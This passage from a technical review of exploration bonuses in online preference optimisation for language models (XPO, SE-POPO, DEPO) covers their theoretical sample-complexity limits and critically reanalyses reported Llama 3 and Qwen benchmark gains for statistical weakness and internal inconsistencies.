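where Z_θ = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β). Since log Z_θ is convex, subtracting it makes the bonus concave. Each labelled pair adds the curvature σ′(⟨θ, ψ⟩) · ψψᵀ, and each bonus term subtracts α/β² times the covariance of φ under π_θ. The total can curve up in some directions and down in others, which allows several local minima.

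In the theorem, α is proportional to β when the other factors are fixed, so α/β² grows as 1/β. As β approaches zero, β log Z_θ approaches the largest value of ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ over all responses. The learner then has to find the θ that makes this largest value as high as possible, and any response could be the one that attains it. Xie and colleagues note that for a suitable α the loss converges to the standard form of global optimism, for which no efficient general method is known. They also state that the loss becomes convex when β is well above R_max. The loss is therefore easiest to minimise where greedy sampling already works well.

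### Does computation require a good base model?

Foster and colleagues distinguish the number of labels a learner needs from the number of responses it has to sample from the model. Their learner observes numerical rewards, uses log-linear policies with d features, and learns a response's features only by sampling it. Let C⋆ be the largest ratio π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). XPO needs about d²/g² labels for a target gap g, whatever C⋆ is. But in the worst case, any algorithm has to sample at least on the order of

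min( exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C⋆ )

responses, unless it collects labels for a constant fraction of all possible responses.

In the proof, the learner must find the one good response to a single prompt. A policy π_θ is unlikely to produce it unless θ points in almost exactly the right direction. The learner can try different directions, which takes exponentially many attempts in d, or draw about C⋆ responses from the reference model until the good one appears. With enough features and a large C⋆, the minimum number of attempts is exp(1/(2β)), which is about 150 at β = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.01. Efficient computation therefore requires good coverage by the reference model, even though label efficiency doesn't. The result assumes that the learner can't query the probability of a text of its choice, although a language model can compute this.

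The SpannerSampling algorithm comes close to this limit. It first draws many pairs of responses from the reference policy and requests reward labels only for pairs whose feature difference points in a poorly explored direction, so the number of labels stays bounded however many pairs it draws. It then fits a reward function, sets it to zero wherever the estimate is still uncertain, and samples from the resulting policy by drawing responses from the reference policy and rejecting most of them.

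Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are 10,000 labels and a trillion sampled responses when d = 10, R_max = 1, β = g = 0.1 and C⋆ = 100. Each answer from the finished policy also requires about C⋆ draws from the reference policy.

The rejection step matters because it lets the learner explore with distributions outside its policy class. XPO and online DPO label only responses sampled from policies in the class. Foster and colleagues prove that no method with this restriction can both be label-efficient and run in time polynomial in d, exp(1/β) and 1/g on every problem. The proof assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time even for randomised algorithms.

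The features can encode a logical formula, so that responses correspond to clauses and parameters to assignments of true and false. Unless an assignment satisfies many clauses, the corresponding policy nearly always gives a useless response, so finding an informative policy means solving the logic problem. For log-linear policies, the conjecture therefore rules out an efficient implementation of XPO that works in every case. Gradient descent could still work well on ordinary preference data.

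Exploring token by token can take much less computation. If π⋆ is log-linear at every token, a second algorithm's computation depends on the largest probability ratio for a single token. A ratio of 2 at each of 100 tokens multiplies to about 10³⁰ over the whole sequence. However, a reward that is linear in the features does not guarantee that π⋆ is log-linear at every token.

### XPO on Llama 3

Xie and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained to follow instructions. Each of the three rounds used about 20,000 prompts with two responses per prompt, and another 8-billion-parameter model labelled the responses. The baseline was the same procedure with α = 0, so both used the same number of labels. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks on which a stronger model judges the answers.

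| Round | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.27 | 22.14 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 23.68 | 24.65 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 27.33 | 29.35 | 24.9 | 27.2 |

In the first round, both methods train on responses from the same starting model, so the bonus can't yet have improved the data. XPO was slightly behind in that round and ahead afterwards, as one would expect if exploration caused its later lead.

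But the final leads of 2.0 and 2.3 points are small, given Xie and colleagues' warning that runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points. If 3.5 points is about two standard deviations of the difference between two runs, a 2-point lead is only about 1.1 standard deviations. Reliably detecting a true gain of 2 points would take about six runs of each method.

The bonus was also very weak. At the start of training, a unit change in a response's log-probability changes the DPO loss for that pair by β/2 = 0.05 and the bonus by α = 0.00001. If the code sums both terms over the same pairs, as the description suggests, the DPO loss initially had 5,000 times as much effect as the bonus.

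The paper also presents XPO, which generated two responses per prompt, as competitive with a model trained on the best and worst of eight. That model scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. But DPO without a bonus also beat that model on Arena-Hard with two responses per prompt, so exploration doesn't explain why fewer responses were enough on that benchmark.

XPO also appeared to help on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, where its score stayed near 76 over the three rounds while DPO's fell from 77.8 to 72.9. But DPO did not decline in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which used different prompts and a different labeller. It scored 76.6 after the first round and 77.6 after the third.

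### Exploration or a different regulariser?

Chen and colleagues trained a similar Llama 3 model for three rounds with each method, using a reward model as the labeller. The final results were as follows.

| | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 score | 36.10 | 38.23 | 40.12 |
| MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Win rate on held-out prompts, judged by the training labeller | 72.37% | 73.01% | 73.33% |
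| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts, judged by the training labeller | 91.30% | 91.80% | 92.42% |
| Average response length on AlpacaEval 2 | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

XPO leads DPO by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same margin as in the original test. This second positive result strengthens the evidence, but under the same assumption about noise, the average of the two leads is still only 1.7 standard deviations from zero.

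SE-POPO's lead of 4.0 points is at the upper end of the seed variation that Xie and colleagues describe. Chen and colleagues also chose α for both XPO and SE-POPO from five values by AlpacaEval score, then reported results on the same benchmark, whereas DPO has no α to tune. If all five values were equally good and runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the best of the five would score about 1.4 points above average by luck.

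The evaluation on held-out prompts is closest to the setting the theory assumes, because it uses the same prompt distribution and labeller as training. SE-POPO leads DPO by only one point in this evaluation.

The first round helps separate exploration from other effects of the bonus, because all three methods train on responses from the same starting model. SE-POPO already led DPO by 1.9 points on the AlpacaEval prompts after that round, and better data cannot explain that lead. The lead was still 1.9 points after the second round and 1.1 after the third. On held-out prompts, it grew from 0.1 points to 1.7 before falling to 1.0, which fits exploration better.

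Longer answers are one possible reason for the early lead. After the first round, SE-POPO's responses averaged 1,797 in length and DPO's 1,645. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra length to their simplified bonus and suggest the full version would counteract it.

As implemented, SE-POPO and XPO also differ less than one would expect from their theorems. At the start of training, SE-POPO's bonus pushes down the log-probability of a sampled response with strength αβ/4 = 0.0025, compared with 0.001 for XPO. The sigmoid's slope changes little while log-ratios are small, so at first SE-POPO behaves like XPO with a coefficient 2.5 times as large. The test therefore provides little evidence about the advantage of bonuses based on win rates. It also provides little evidence about improving the second sampler at intervals, because every method drew both responses from the current model.

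Cen and colleagues report gains for VPO on summarisation, question answering and chat benchmarks. For offline training, they reverse the sign of the log-probability term, which makes it discourage exploration, and they also report gains. A better benchmark score therefore doesn't by itself show that such a term works by encouraging exploration.

Bai and colleagues report that COPO improves results with Zephyr and Llama 3 models on instruction-following and academic benchmarks. Like SELM, COPO takes one new response and two stored ones, then forms a training pair from the best and worst of the three. The bonus encouraged the new response, but if all three were equally good, that response would be left out of the pair a third of the time.

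### DEPO and the 2026 results

Zhang and colleagues compared DEPO with DPO, XPO and SE-POPO on Llama 3, again over three rounds, using the same prompts and reward model as Chen and colleagues. DEPO scored 41.56 on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.13 for SE-POPO and 36.14 for DPO. Its win rate on held-out prompts was 74.1%, against 73.2% for SE-POPO and 72.5% for DPO. The table lists a margin of about ±0.6 for most of these figures but does not define it or give the number of runs behind it.

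The baseline AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO, XPO and SE-POPO also differ from those in the earlier paper by only 0.04, 0.00 and 0.01 points. If ±0.6 reflects the variation between runs, two independent sets of experiments would agree this closely less than once in 5,000 times. The baselines are therefore probably not an independent replication.

DEPO's lead also depends on its settings. Its main results use β = 0.03, whereas Chen and colleagues used 0.1. At β = 0.1, DEPO's win rate on the AlpacaEval prompts is 92.3%, below SE-POPO's 92.4%. In a separate test of four values of α, two gave DEPO lower win rates than DPO on both sets of prompts.

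The result for the smallest α in that test is especially hard to explain. DEPO becomes DPO as α approaches zero, so a small α should give results similar to DPO's. Instead, the average reward on held-out prompts was −3.89, compared with −2.36 for DPO and −1.94 for DEPO at its best setting. Either a weak bonus lowers the reward and a stronger one raises it, or runs vary by much more than the stated margins. If runs vary that much, DEPO's lead of 0.4 over DPO could be noise.

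Zhang and colleagues also examined the labelled pairs, which tests exploration more directly than a benchmark score does. They represented each pair by 512 features and measured how evenly the pairs spread over the possible directions. They report that DEPO's pairs had an effective dimension of 81% of the maximum, compared with 73% for DPO, and that the ten main directions held 59% of the total variation for DEPO and 69% for DPO.

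These two measures are inconsistent under the printed definitions. The effective dimension is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variation in one direction. If ten directions hold 69% of the total, Σλ² is at least (0.69²/10)(Σλ)², so the effective dimension is at most 21, or 4% of 512. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that DEPO collected more varied comparisons.

In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen 2.5 coding model with 7 billion parameters on programming problems. In each comparison, the program that passed more tests won, so the labels did not depend on a learned reward model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

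| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| DPO | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| SE-POPO | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

DEPO outperformed DPO by 4.9 points on easy problems, 4.3 on medium ones and 1.0 on hard ones. The theory predicts the greatest benefit where the starting model rarely produces a good response, but the lead was largest on easy problems, more than half of which the model could already solve.
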